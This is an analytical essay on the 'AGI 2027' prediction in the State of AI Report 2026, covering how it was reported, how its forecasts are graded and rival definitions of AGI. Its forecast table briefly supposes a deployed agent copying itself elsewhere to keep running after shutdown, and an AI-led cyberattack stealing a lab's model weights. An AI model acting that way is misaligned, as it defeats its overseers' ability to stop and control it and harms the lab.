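# The State of AI Report 2026 and its prediction of AGI in 2027

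## The report, its author and the claim

In November 2026 the Hong Kong outlet etnet reported that the *State of AI Report 2026*, a yearly survey of artificial intelligence from the investment firm Air Street Capital, confidently predicts that AI will surpass broad human intelligence in 2027. The full text of the prediction is "AGI 2027." AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. Etnet added the confidence and the claim that AI will surpass people, where AGI usually means matching them. Both additions affect what a reader should believe, because surpassing people by 2027 is harder than matching them, and a forecaster's confidence counts as evidence only if the forecaster expressed it.

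The prediction is two words long and is the last of nine for the coming year. In the Korean essay *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), Lee (2026) objects that the prediction comes without a definition of AGI.

### Nine editions since 2018

Nathan Benaich, an investor with a PhD in cancer research and computational biology, published the first edition in June 2018 with Ian Hogarth, a fellow investor who later chaired the British government's AI Safety Institute. They wrote it jointly until 2022. Benaich explains in *State of AI Report*, a reference page on the project's website, that he has been the sole author since 2023, with a team at his firm helping to produce it. The second edition also came out in June, and every later one in October. The ninth appeared on 8 October 2026 and has 244 slides, according to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a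 summary for Korean programmers. The length has varied widely between editions, and the archive list in Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* gives 114 pages for 2022 and 313 for 2025.

Each edition covers research, industry, politics and safety, then makes predictions. Since 2025 the report has also included a survey of people who work with AI. Anyone can download the slides for free and reuse them with credit, and many do. State of AI's about page lists citations in *The Economist*, the *Financial Times*, *Fortune* and *Harvard Business Review*, among others. This wide circulation helps explain why a news outlet in Hong Kong picked up two words from the slides.

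The report is widely cited, but the team behind it is small. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), the firm's newsletter post launching the previous edition, thanked three collaborators and seventeen reviewers. For the 2026 edition, Benaich advertised for a research assistant to work about thirty days between July and September, for up to $3,000, on tasks that included checking facts and coordinating peer review. The report's forecasts therefore come from Benaich and a few colleagues, not from a large panel or a statistical model. Visitors to the website can vote on predictions that are still open, but only after Benaich has published them.

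Each October, Benaich publishes a list of predictions for the next twelve months, and the following October he grades each one as a hit, partial or miss. The public State of AI scorecard records all of them since 2018. It now lists "AGI 2027" among the research predictions as an open call, next to 69 forecasts that already have a verdict. In his launch essay for *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) picks out a few successes, including his prediction that the chip company NVIDIA would fail to buy its fellow chip designer Arm. He also predicted that an open-source model would overtake OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek then achieved with R1.

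Any forecaster can pick out a few successes, but Benaich, to his credit, keeps his misses on the same public list and has published essays on some of them, such as "Why we were wrong about humanoids" and "Why we were wrong about Apple". Lee, an outside observer, also notes that few of the many predictions about AI are later graded, and that this series is an exception. Its weakness is that the same person makes and grades the predictions. That does little harm when the facts are plain, as with NVIDIA and Arm, where the deal either closed or did not, but it could do much more harm with AGI.

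The AGI prediction is hard to check because no public record would show that AGI had arrived. Air Street Press also presented several of the 2025 predictions as bare headlines, including "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard" and "Trump bans state AI laws", but anyone could check those against a public ranking or a legal text.

### Air Street Capital's interests

Air Street Capital is a venture capital firm, so it makes money if the young companies it buys stakes in become more valuable. Benaich founded the firm and runs it as general partner. It invests between $500,000 and $10 million at a time in US and European companies that build their products around AI, in fields including industry-specific software, tools for programmers, biotechnology, security and defence. Benaich has invested in AI companies since 2013.

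Benaich is open about his investments in AI companies. In the launch essay he argues that robotics is nearing its "GPT-2 moment", a comparison with the 2019 language model that first showed many people what larger models might do. He says he sees the change through his own investments and names four: Sereact, which makes software for warehouse robots; Wayve, which works on self-driving cars; Black Forest Labs, which trains image generators; and Odyssey, which builds models that simulate visual worlds. Air Street Capital's *2025 Year in Review* covers the firm's portfolio and the State of AI Report together, as parts of one year's work. DeepLearning.AI, an education company that reviewed the 2025 edition in *The Year AI Went Industrial*, noted that Benaich acknowledges conflicts of interest.

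Benaich also claims that the report is independent, stating on the reference page that it "is not sponsored by any AI vendor or lab". The about page distinguishes it from "vendor-sponsored reports". There is no reason to doubt this, and it matters because a company that pays for a report can influence its conclusions. But the publisher, Air Street, has a larger interest that the lack of sponsorship does not remove. It invests in AI companies, including the laboratory Black Forest Labs, and can gain when investors grow more excited about AI laboratories.

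I suspect many investors would say that readers need to discount for that less than it might seem, and they would have a point.

Air Street backs small software companies, so it would not obviously profit from AGI in 2027. If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had a system that could do any intellectual job, many start-ups selling software to a single industry would no longer be needed. Benaich must also review his predictions in public a year later, which is some check on wishful thinking. Still, the general belief that AI is advancing fast helps Air Street and its companies raise money long before anyone can test a predicted date. That is a reason to examine the evidence for the prediction more closely, though it does not make the prediction false.

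### AGI and superintelligence

AGI concerns breadth of ability. A chess program that beats every human player is nowhere near AGI, because it can do nothing else. A system that could keep a company's accounts, draft its contracts, debug its software and plan its experiments about as well as the people who now do those jobs would be a fair candidate. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds people, including the best experts, across nearly all intellectual tasks. Benaich (2025), in *2025年人工智能现状报告*, a Chinese site's copy of the previous year's edition, conceded that neither term has an agreed definition, and used AGI for machines that could "match" people.

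On paper the two are successive levels of ability, but real systems do not improve evenly across tasks. Benaich calls the leading models' abilities "spiky" because the models are far ahead of most people at some tasks and behind them at others. Such a system can surpass human experts in one field years before it matches an ordinary office worker in another, so news that AI has beaten people at one task does not show that AGI has arrived.

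### Dates, probabilities and medians

"AGI 2027." is a forecast that gives an event and a year but no probability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about imminent AGI, made the opposite forecast in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*: "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)." The two forecasts may reflect a sharp disagreement, or a much smaller one between people who would put the chance at 55 percent and 40 percent.

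A probability forecast, such as "a 60 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027", includes the probability that a bare date lacks, so it can be scored more finely. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. If 2027 ended without AGI, a forecaster who had said 60 percent would score 0.6 squared, or 0.36, and one who had said 95 percent would score about 0.90. Scores over many forecasts show which forecasters accurately judge how much they know.

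It would be unfair to Benaich to read the bare date as a claim of certainty. In October 2025 Air Street Press scored its predictions from the year before at five out of ten. Those predictions were also stated without qualification, so he clearly doesn't use such statements to mean certainty. He doesn't say whether he thinks the probability of AGI in 2027 is, for example, 30 percent or 80 percent.

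Many forecasters summarise their view with a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 8 percent in 2030, with the rest spread over later years or never. Their median is 2030, when the running total passes 50 percent, but the most likely single year is 2027. They could honestly write "AGI 2027" as a best guess at the year, while giving it an 80 percent chance of being wrong, and also say that their median is 2030.

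For the same reason, a late median does not rule out an early date. Lee reports a median of 2050 for AGI from LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly about AI. With that median, the panel could still give 2027 either a tiny chance or a one-in-ten chance.

Some forecasters give a range of dates instead. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual pace of AI progress with the pace in a detailed scenario they had helped to write. They first estimated the actual pace at about 65 percent of the scenario's, then revised that to nearer 75 percent in July 2026. At 65 percent, they calculated, the progression from fully automated programming to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Because they had filled the scenario with numbers they could check later, they could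 measure how far behind schedule events were, rather than only whether they were late.

### Resolution criteria

A resolution criterion is a rule, written in advance, for deciding whether a prediction came true. Some of Benaich's older predictions come close to including one. In 2020 he and Hogarth predicted "the first 10 trillion parameter model". Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside an AI model, and they can be counted. Scoring the prediction still required some judgement. The scorecard marks it as a hit because Microsoft demonstrated training for models of up to 32 trillion parameters, but a strict reader might have wanted a finished model that somebody used.

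AGI needs a much more detailed definition. For LEAP's question, according to Lee, AI must outperform the top 10 percent of experts on 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. A system that beat those experts on 80 percent of the tasks would not qualify, nor would one that beat them on 95 percent at ten times the human cost, though many people who used either system would call it AGI.

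## Checking the reported claim against the report's words

Etnet (經濟通) reported four ideas: that the report is confident, that AI will surpass people, that the measure is broad human intelligence, and that this will happen in 2027. Only the year appears in the line that Benaich published. Etnet writes in Chinese, and an English paraphrase of its article can show which ideas it reported but not which verb it used. It is therefore fair to check the ideas, not the wording, against what Benaich and his team have written.

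### Where the line appears

The scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), is the plainest source. It labels the prediction "Research" for its topic, "2026 → 2027" for the years of the forecast and its grading, and "Open". Older forecasts further down the page each have a verdict and a sentence or two of justification. An open forecast has only its wording and labels, so the scorecard doesn't expand the two words into a fuller claim.

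As far as the coverage shows, the scorecard isn't shortened from a longer text on the slides. Lee and PyTorchKR both quote the same two words. PyTorchKR places the grades for the previous year's forecasts on slide 237 of 244. Every edition ends with its predictions, so a reader has to go through nearly the whole deck to reach this one.

The website also has question-and-answer pages about the 2026 edition, and one covers the 2027 predictions. There Lee found a short reason for the forecast but no calculation. In his Korean rendering, AI is progressing so fast that the report expects AGI in 2027. The page adds the verb "expects", which is the best support for etnet's "confidently".

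The launch essay does not include the reported prediction of AGI in 2027. In the version on the report's own site, *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) says there are nine predictions and describes three. He wants to see whether an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user with little supervision) can improve through a month of work, because that would be a practical measure of continual learning. He also wants to know whether an autonomous AI team can beat human-led research, because that would reveal something about the models' research taste. He expects AI labs to launch cyberdefence products because he sees no other way to deal with the threats. The essay never uses the abbreviation AGI, and it mentions superintelligence only because the term appears in a White House executive order.

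The omission is curious, because you might expect someone who felt sure that AGI was less than fifteen months away to mention it in an essay that takes almost eighteen minutes to read aloud. It doesn't prove that Benaich doubts the forecast. He may have thought that a two-word prediction needed no introduction, or he may have wanted to draw readers to the page with all nine predictions, where he invites them to vote. But people who know the report only for its AGI prediction will have a different impression of it from people who read Benaich's own summary.

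Benaich also embedded a video in the version of the essay that his firm's newsletter carried on 8 October, and State of AI Report invites visitors to watch his presentation. Anything he says there about AGI could help explain what he meant, but it could not change the forecast. Benaich will grade the prediction's original wording, and on a page about the project's accuracy, State of AI Report (2026) promises never to edit that wording after publication.

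### The other eight forecasts

The accuracy page also states that each of the team's predictions should be checkable within about a year and have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". The table lists all nine forecasts for 2027 in shortened form, in the scorecard's order, with Lee's opinion of how easily an outsider could grade each one from public information.

| Forecast | Label | Lee's rating |
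|---|---|---|
| Visa or Mastercard writes a dispute rule that settles who is liable when an AI agent buys something | Policy | Easy: card companies publish their rules |
| An agent fails half as often on new tasks after a month of customer work, with no new model | Research | Hard: companies measure failure differently |
| A US regulator or exchange blames an abnormal share-price move on correlated orders from private investors' agents | Industry | Easy: there would be an official statement |
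| An AI-led cyberattack steals the complete weights (the trained parameters) of a leading lab's closed model | Safety | Medium: the theft might stay secret |
| A US state makes businesses accept cancellations and claims from consumers' agents | Policy | Easy: laws are public |
| An autonomous AI team, choosing its own agenda, beats human-led model research on equal time and computing power | Research | Hard: who decides what counts as beating? |
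| A deployed agent copies itself elsewhere and keeps running after the shutdown of the original | Safety | Medium: it depends on disclosure |
| US AI labs officially launch products that help others defend against cyber threats from frontier AI | Safety | Easy: a launch is public |
| "AGI 2027." | Research | Impossible: no definition |

Lee is a little generous in places. He rates the forecast about cyberdefence products as easy, but it doesn't say how many labs have to launch one, or what separates a frontier product from an ordinary security tool. Still, two people who disagreed about that forecast would at least be arguing over the same few products, whereas they could agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

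A threshold also makes a failed forecast useful. In 2025 Benaich predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5 percent of its online sales from purchases by AI agents, and that spending on advertising for such agents would reach $5 billion. Agents did start buying things, and the founder of one company, Instinct, reported about $1 billion in yearly transactions. But the evidence didn't establish either figure in the forecast, and Benaich marked it a miss. Lee calls this the most useful of the previous year's predictions because its numbers helped readers see that agent shopping had begun but was still small. He argues that readers will learn nothing from "AGI 2027", whether people call it right or wrong.

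That last judgement is too harsh. If no AI could do most office jobs without constant help by December 2027, nearly everyone would agree that the forecast had failed, even without a definition. Few people would call it wrong if AI had taken over most of that work by then. The missing definition is a problem for the wide range of outcomes in between, where the "spiky" systems of late 2026 already fall.

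The scorecard shows that Benaich has never before predicted AGI itself. Of his 78 public forecasts since 2018, five earlier ones contain the abbreviation AGI, all from 2021 and 2022, and all five use it to describe companies and their research. In one, he predicted that NVIDIA would announce a strategic relationship with "an AGI focused organisation". In another, he predicted that a politician would back a proposal to regulate "AGI Labs" like biosafety labs. Benaich could grade these forecasts without defining AGI, and his past verdicts contain no standard for what counts as AGI.

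"AGI 2027." is also the only one of the 78 without a verb, so readers can't tell exactly what event it predicts. "A lab announces AGI", "a lab builds AGI" and "most experts agree that AGI exists" are different events, and the first could happen years before the third. Anyone who turns the line into a sentence has to choose one.

### Confidence

Neither the scorecard nor the launch essay gives a probability for the forecast, but Benaich usually states his predictions this flatly. In 2025, for example, he said that a video game generated by AI in real time "becomes the year's most-watched title on Twitch", the streaming site. The five most-watched games by September 2026 were long-established titles such as *League of Legends* and *Counter-Strike*, and he recorded the prediction as a miss.

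His team also says on its accuracy page that most of its predictions are "low base-rate events", meaning kinds of events that seldom happen in any given year. The team prefers them because a forecaster who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen could score well and tell readers nothing. Of the 69 forecasts that Benaich and his colleagues have graded, 33 were hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. So an unhedged prediction on this list has come fully true slightly less than half the time, which is respectable for unusual events.

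If the answer page says "expects", that gives Etnet some support. The word ordinarily means that AGI in 2027 is more likely than not, which most people would call a strong claim. But someone who thinks an event is 55 percent likely can say they expect it without being confident. Lee also quotes the same website describing the forecasts as outlooks to revisit, not as observed results.

"Bold" would have been a safer word than "confident." A forecast is bold when it goes well beyond what most informed people believe, and confident when the forecaster gives it a high probability. A person can make a bold forecast while thinking it will probably fail, and investors in young companies regularly do something similar. Lee goes further and suggests that the AGI line may be closer to a declaration for the report's tenth anniversary than to a serious measurement. (The tenth edition should come out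 in October 2027, while ten years from the first edition would be June 2028.) If he is right, Benaich never meant to give a probability. But Benaich put the line on a list of forecasts that he has promised to grade, so readers can reasonably treat it as a forecast.

### Surpassing broad human intelligence

The forecast contains no comparison with people, so one has to come from the meaning of AGI. Benaich used that term in the previous edition to mean matching people, so "surpassing" overstates the prediction.

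Some other forecasters do include surpassing humans in their definition of AGI, so Etnet's version is not absurd. LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform experts, and someone with that definition in mind could write "surpass" in good faith. But they would be attributing LEAP's idea of AGI to Benaich.

The phrase "broad human intelligence" appears in neither the forecast nor the launch essay. It is probably the newspaper's explanation of "general" for readers who don't know the abbreviation AGI, and it is a reasonable one, since "general" does refer to breadth. But in a sentence about what the report predicts, readers take the phrase for the report's own standard. They may then ask whether AI has surpassed broad human intelligence by the end of 2027, which Benaich never asked.

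### Twelve months or a calendar year

Only the year in etnet's claim comes straight from the source, and it is unclear when the forecast period ends. In the launch essay, Benaich puts the nine forecasts under the heading "Our AI predictions for 2027" and, a few lines later, calls them predictions "for the next 12 months". The 12-month period runs from publication to 8 October 2027, while the 2027 calendar year starts and ends twelve weeks later than that period.

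The other eight forecasts name no date, so a reader can simply apply the twelve months, but this one names 2027. The year may override the general rule, in which case AGI on 15 December 2027 would make the prediction come true. Or "2027" may only repeat the heading of the list, in which case the forecast consists of the word "AGI" and expires in October 2027 with the others. The start of the period is also unclear, because AGI in December 2026 would fall within the twelve months but be too early for a forecast about 2027.

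Benaich will probably grade the forecast before 31 December 2027, because the assessment promised in the scorecard is due that year and new editions come out in October. Most people who read "in 2027" in a newspaper, however, would assume that the forecaster has until the end of the year, and the sentence that Lee found on the answer page supports that reading.

He has faced this problem before, and his verdicts don't settle it:

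- In 2023 he predicted that a generative AI media company would face an investigation over misuse during the 2024 US election. The next edition appeared before the vote. He gave the forecast a partial, with the explanation "Not yet, but there's still time."
- In 2025 he predicted that opposition to data centres would spread across the United States and sway certain elections in 2026. The opposition did become a campaign issue, and critics of data centres won primaries, but the report came out a month before the November elections. He gave this a partial as well.
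- The forecast about Twitch concerned the most-watched title of the year. Benaich used figures from 1 January to 1 September and recorded a miss with four months of the year left.

The data-centre verdict is easy to defend because half of the prediction had already happened. The election verdict is harder to defend, since he gave half credit because an event that had not occurred still might. If he graded "AGI 2027" the same way in October 2027, it could get a partial even with no sign of AGI, though it would be a miss if he followed the Twitch example.

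The accuracy page counts forecasts that come true late as misses, because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast." Its example is a 2023 prediction that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. This happened later, but the prediction is still scored as a miss. By the same rule, if Benaich recorded a miss in October 2027 and a lab produced something that everyone accepted as AGI in November, the scorecard would still show a miss for a prediction that etnet's readers had seen come true.

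This doubt matters because twelve weeks is almost a quarter of the period in question, and Benaich bases his forecast on AI moving very fast. He could remove the doubt by adding a date to the scorecard in a note, without changing the original wording.

### How others reported the line

PyTorchKR also gave the prediction a prominent place. Its headline of 2 November 2026 lists the race between three leading AI labs, security incidents involving agents, and "AGI 2027". But it reports the line more carefully than etnet does. It keeps the words in English and in quotation marks, identifies them as the last of nine predictions, and adds no adverb. It also warns readers that the document contains many first-person opinions from an author who is an investor, and it marks those opinions as his. In its table of the report's nine topics, the entry for the predictions chapter gives the previous year's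 result of two hits, five partials and three misses.

A drawback of this restraint is that a reader who doesn't know what AGI means learns nothing from seeing it in quotation marks. This matters more for a general news outlet than for PyTorchKR, which can assume that programmers know the term.

Lee's article is about the missing definition. He took the line from the report's own page of predictions, and background such as the number of slides from issue 592 of the newsletter *Sync*, which came out three days after the report. His article is the most critical of the Korean accounts, yet it also contains the best defence of Benaich's silence. People don't agree on what AGI is, and the definition they choose largely determines the date. Depending on how strict it is, they can place AGI decades away or say that it is already here. Leaving the definition blank could therefore be the honest choice.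 But Benaich did give a date, and if the date depends mostly on the definition, it tells readers very little without one, so honesty would seem to require giving both or neither.

These accounts differ mostly in how much each one added. Etnet turned two words into a complete sentence, so it had to supply a verb, an object and some indication of how strongly the author meant it. It could instead have reported that in October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report* with the words "AGI 2027", without giving a probability or a test for whether AGI had arrived.

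## What the report means by AGI

Benaich defined AGI a year before he predicted it, in the glossary that opened the 2025 edition. He used the term for machines that could match "the full range of human cognitive ability across all economically valuable tasks", and artificial superintelligence (ASI) for machines that went on to exceed that range.

Benaich's definition sets a high bar, mostly because of the word "all". Suppose the economy consisted of ten equally valuable kinds of work, and an AI system did nine of them better than any person but the tenth worse than a trainee. The system would not be AGI, and improving at the nine would not change that, because the definition depends on the work the system does worst.

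Benaich didn't specify which people the machine must match, and matching a typical bookkeeper is much easier than matching the best one in the country. It is also unclear whether manual work counts. Plumbing is economically valuable, and a plumber has to diagnose faults as well as fit pipes. A system without a body could qualify if it only has to match the diagnosis, but doing the whole job would require good robots, and he thinks robotics is only now approaching its GPT-2 moment.

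### Does the 2026 edition keep the definition?

Neither the State of AI Report scorecard nor the launch essay defines AGI. The reference page on the project's website has a list headed "Entity Definitions", but Benaich uses it to describe himself, his firm, the report and two data sets. (That page dates from July 2026, three months before the new edition.)

Benaich has probably shortened, moved or cut the glossary in the 2026 deck. In 2025 it came after the cover, the notes on contributors and an introduction, and it filled at least two slides. According to PyTorchKR, slide 5 of the 2026 deck is a chart ranking the leading models, which leaves little room before it for a glossary of that length. A definition of AGI could still appear elsewhere in the 244 slides.

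Lee is therefore right that the forecast comes without a definition, if he means the line itself and the web pages he cites about it. His objection would be too strong if applied to the whole series, because Benaich told readers in October 2025 what he meant by AGI. If he has changed the meaning since then, he should say so. Until he does, the 2025 wording is the best guide to what he is predicting, though someone who sees only "AGI 2027." on the scorecard wouldn't know that it exists.

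### Matching and surpassing

If the 2025 definition still holds, etnet's "surpassing" describes ASI, for which Benaich gave no date. In practice, AGI and ASI would overlap a good deal. No one person is a competent accountant, chemist, translator and air traffic controller, so a machine that matched people at every valuable task would already surpass each individual in breadth. Because today's models are so uneven, AI that had caught up with people at its worst task would also be far ahead of them at its best ones, and would probably look superhuman to most users from the first day. To count as ASI, it would have to surpass the best experts even at its weakest tasks. That could take a few more months or many years, and Benaich's definition gives no basis for estimating which.

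Etnet's wording may be an innocent shortening of a phrase such as "match or exceed", which many people use to define AGI. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes several leading companies as aiming for AI that can "match or surpass humans across most cognitive domains". A journalist who shortened that phrase to "surpass" would drop the easier alternative and keep only the harder one. Etnet's other addition, "broad human intelligence", is a fair paraphrase of the 2025 glossary.

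### OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, AI has to beat people instead of just equalling them, as Benaich requires, but it has to do so at most work instead of all of it. In the imaginary economy with ten kinds of work, a system that worked on its own and beat people at six of them would meet only OpenAI's definition, while a system that exactly equalled people at all ten would meet only Benaich's.

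Like LEAP's definition, the charter's would justify etnet's "surpassing". It has its own gap, because it doesn't specify whether "most" work is measured by hours, wages or number of occupations. AI could pass the halfway mark on one of these measures years before the others.

Some people avoid these problems by defining AGI by its economic effects. METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, gives two examples: $100 billion in profits, from a reported agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, and world economic growth of 10 percent, from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Anyone can look up such figures, but a company could earn $100 billion from a popular product that is far from general, and growth could stay low for years after AGI if businesses were slow to adopt it.

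### DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposed replacing the single threshold with a scale. It separated how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can handle.

For general systems, the lowest level is "emerging AGI", which is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. The higher levels compare AI with people who have the relevant skill. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* explains that "competent AGI" has to reach the 50th percentile of skilled people and "expert AGI" the 90th, while superintelligence has to beat everyone. The levels measure performance on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as planning and judging one's own work. The DeepMind researchers thought "competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

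Comparing AI with skilled people sets a much higher bar than comparing it with the average adult. Most adults can't write a contract or read an X-ray, so a system could beat the average adult at both and still be useless to a law firm or a hospital. Todd defends DeepMind's choice by arguing that employers look for people who specialise in the job rather than hiring at random. DeepMind still rated the best systems as "emerging" when it updated the paper in 2025.

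### Ten abilities and a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its standard from psychology instead of the economy. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". People who disagree about when AGI will come can evidently agree on this definition, since the paper's co-authors include Gary Marcus, who expects no AGI by the end of 2027, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field who now warns of its dangers, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

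"A Definition of AGI" tests for ten abilities, taken from a theory that psychologists developed from decades of intelligence tests on people: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability is worth ten points, and AGI would score 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27. GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 57, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it learned nothing lasting from its conversations.

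The strongest models of late 2026 would surely score higher than GPT-5. But a total score can be misleading when every ability counts equally. A system with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90, which sounds close to AGI, but it would forget each day's work by the next day.

Developers work around this by giving models very long inputs or files of notes to reread. Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept this as proof of the ability, since it can hide the ability's absence. People keep notes too, but they also get better at a job as they do it, and notes about last week's mistakes don't by themselves give anyone skill. Benaich also seems to regard the problem as unsolved, since another of his forecasts for 2027 is that an agent will halve its failure rate after a month of work for customers.

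### The case that AGI is already here

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics in California whose fields include philosophy, data science and linguistics. They argued that AI had already reached human-level intelligence by any reasonable criteria.

Chen and his co-authors think machines should be judged generally intelligent by the same standard as people. We normally credit people with general intelligence because they can do many different kinds of things (breadth) and do them well (depth), without asking for perfection or universal ability. The common idea that AGI must be able to do almost everything a human can do sets a higher standard, which no single person meets. Current models converse, write code, solve hard mathematical problems and work in dozens of languages.

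The argument works well against definitions that demand perfection, but I think it is weaker on what we can infer from a performance. When a lawyer writes a good brief, her employer can safely assume that she will remember the client next week and notice if someone hands her the wrong file, because these abilities go together in people. GPT-5 scored ten for mathematics and zero for memory storage, which shows that a model's abilities don't reliably go together, so a few impressive samples of its work are weaker evidence of what else it can do.

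Karthik Duraisamy, an engineering professor, responded within days and largely agreed. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, called the comment "rather excellent" and wrote that the latest models had amazed him. Weeks earlier he had been drafting a guide to 2026 for AI sceptics. But his title adds two adjectives that the *Nature* comment did not use, and with "jagged" he concedes the point about uneven abilities.

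EJ Tech's *All posts tagged "AGI"*, a Hong Kong site's list of its own coverage, shows that others have since made their own claims about AGI. In April, after winning a major computing prize, Matei Zaharia, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, said that it had already arrived. A month later the site reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought AGI might be as little as four years away and wanted to test for it with Einstein's theories. Both men know very well what current models can do. They disagree at least partly about what "AGI" means, because Hassabis's test requires a theory like Einstein's, which hardly any human has produced.

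The research firm Forrester gives an even clearer example in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It judges that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has reached the first of four stages in a definition it published thirteen months earlier. At that stage, AI is effective "within a specific domain and under close supervision". It is strange to call such a system general when it is restricted to one domain. Forrester also concedes that these models don't adapt to a user's preferences over months or build up shared context as a colleague does. Hendrycks and his co-authors would probably agree with nearly all of that description but conclude that AGI has not arrived.

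### The same models under six standards

The table applies the definitions to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest models available to the public in December 2026. The verdicts are estimates because most of the definitions don't include a test.

| Definition | What AI must do | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* comment, 2026 | Show breadth and depth, without perfection | Already here | The authors accepted weaker models in February |
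| DeepMind, "emerging" | Equal or slightly beat unskilled people across many tasks | Already here | Earlier models had reached this level |
| DeepMind, "competent" | Equal the median skilled person at most non-physical tasks | Close | Strong results, but weak planning and self-checking on open-ended work |
| Ten-ability score, 2025 | Match a well-educated adult in all ten abilities | Close | Lasting memory |
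| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Beat people at most valuable work, with high autonomy | Not yet | People still set and supervise much of the work |
| State of AI glossary, 2025 | Match people at all valuable tasks | Not yet | The tasks that AI does worst |

The two "close" verdicts are the most open to argument. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own staff on any task from its work. Models may still be close to "competent AGI", because Epoch's researchers are probably well above the median for their profession, and a model can fall short of them while equalling a typical analyst. The verdict on the ten abilities depends on whether a model's notes and files count as memory. The models may be very close if they do, but otherwise giving models memory could be a hard research problem, and "close" would be too generous.

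OpenAI's definition could also move up a row or two, depending on what counts as "economically valuable work". If only work done at a computer counted, the models would be much nearer to meeting the definition, though autonomy would remain an obstacle. Benaich notes in the launch essay that even at Anthropic, where Claude leads a growing share of the research on new models, people set and supervise the tasks. If manual work counts as well, the models clearly don't meet the definition yet.

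Someone could accept every fact in the table about what the models can do and still give any of the three answers to whether AGI exists, depending on the definition they use. Under LEAP's definition, which requires AI to beat top experts at a limited cost, the answer would also be "not yet".

### Should Benaich have defined it?

There is a respectable case for leaving AGI undefined. In Sequoia Capital's *2026* (2026), investors at another venture capital firm recall asking some leading researchers how they defined AGI. The researchers answered that each had a private definition, but "we'll know it when we see it". People use many words that way. Nobody can give the exact number of hairs that separates a bald man from one with thinning hair, yet we mostly agree about who is bald.

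An exact test can also fail to measure what matters about a prediction, as the debatable hit for the 10-trillion-parameter model showed. A precise definition of AGI could cause a bigger version of this problem, because a company could build a system to pass the chosen test and make the forecast come true without the change in the world that makes people care about AGI. If Benaich relies on the ordinary meaning instead, informed readers in 2027 can judge the forecast using knowledge that nobody had in 2026.

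This defence works for words whose clear cases are far apart and whose borderline cases are rare. AGI was such a word in 2018, when every system obviously fell short of it, but by late 2026 the best models are borderline cases. The researchers were confident that they would know AGI when they saw it, yet well-informed people now disagree about whether the same systems qualify. Sequoia Capital calls the definition "elusive" but also announces that AGI is "here, now".

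Benaich also has less excuse than most for leaving the term undefined, because the previous year's glossary had a definition. The State of AI Report describes its yearly predictions as "falsifiable", meaning that events could prove them wrong. Referring readers to that glossary would have taken perhaps ten words and made this prediction much easier to test. It would not have answered every question about manual work or which people to match, but it would have ruled out most of the entries in the table.

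Even without that pointer, the prediction partly shows what Benaich meant by AGI. Nobody forecasts for next year something they think has already happened, so when he wrote "AGI 2027" in October 2026, he can't have meant the standard of the *Nature* comment or Forrester's first stage. His other forecasts suggest that he didn't mean AI that matches people at all valuable tasks either. Such AI would have to learn on the job as people do and do research without someone else choosing the questions, and Benaich lists an advance of each kind as a separate forecast for the same year.

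If Benaich still uses the 2025 definition, those forecasts also limit how confident he can be about AGI. AGI can't be more likely than the abilities it requires, so someone who doubted that agents would learn from a month of work by late 2027 should doubt AGI by then even more. This inference is not exact, because an agent could learn as well as a person and still not halve its failure rate in a month. Under that definition, Benaich is predicting that AI will reach human level within about fifteen months, even at the work it now does worst.

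## The evidence the report gives

The only reason Lee found on the website's answer page was that AI is progressing very fast. That describes a speed, and a forecaster who wants a date also needs to know how far AI still has to go. The launch essay contains plenty of evidence about the speed and some frank remarks about the distance, but Benaich doesn't use either to argue for AGI in 2027. Anyone who wants such an argument has to assemble it from the essay's parts. A fair version would go like this:

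1. AI already does very well on most tests of intellectual ability, and hard new tests last only months.
2. Better models and better tools will remove the weaknesses that remain.
3. AI does a growing share of the research behind new models, so progress will stay fast or get faster.
4. Robots are beginning to cope with unfamiliar tasks, so physical work won't hold AI back for long.
5. AI will therefore match people at the full range of tasks by the end of 2027.

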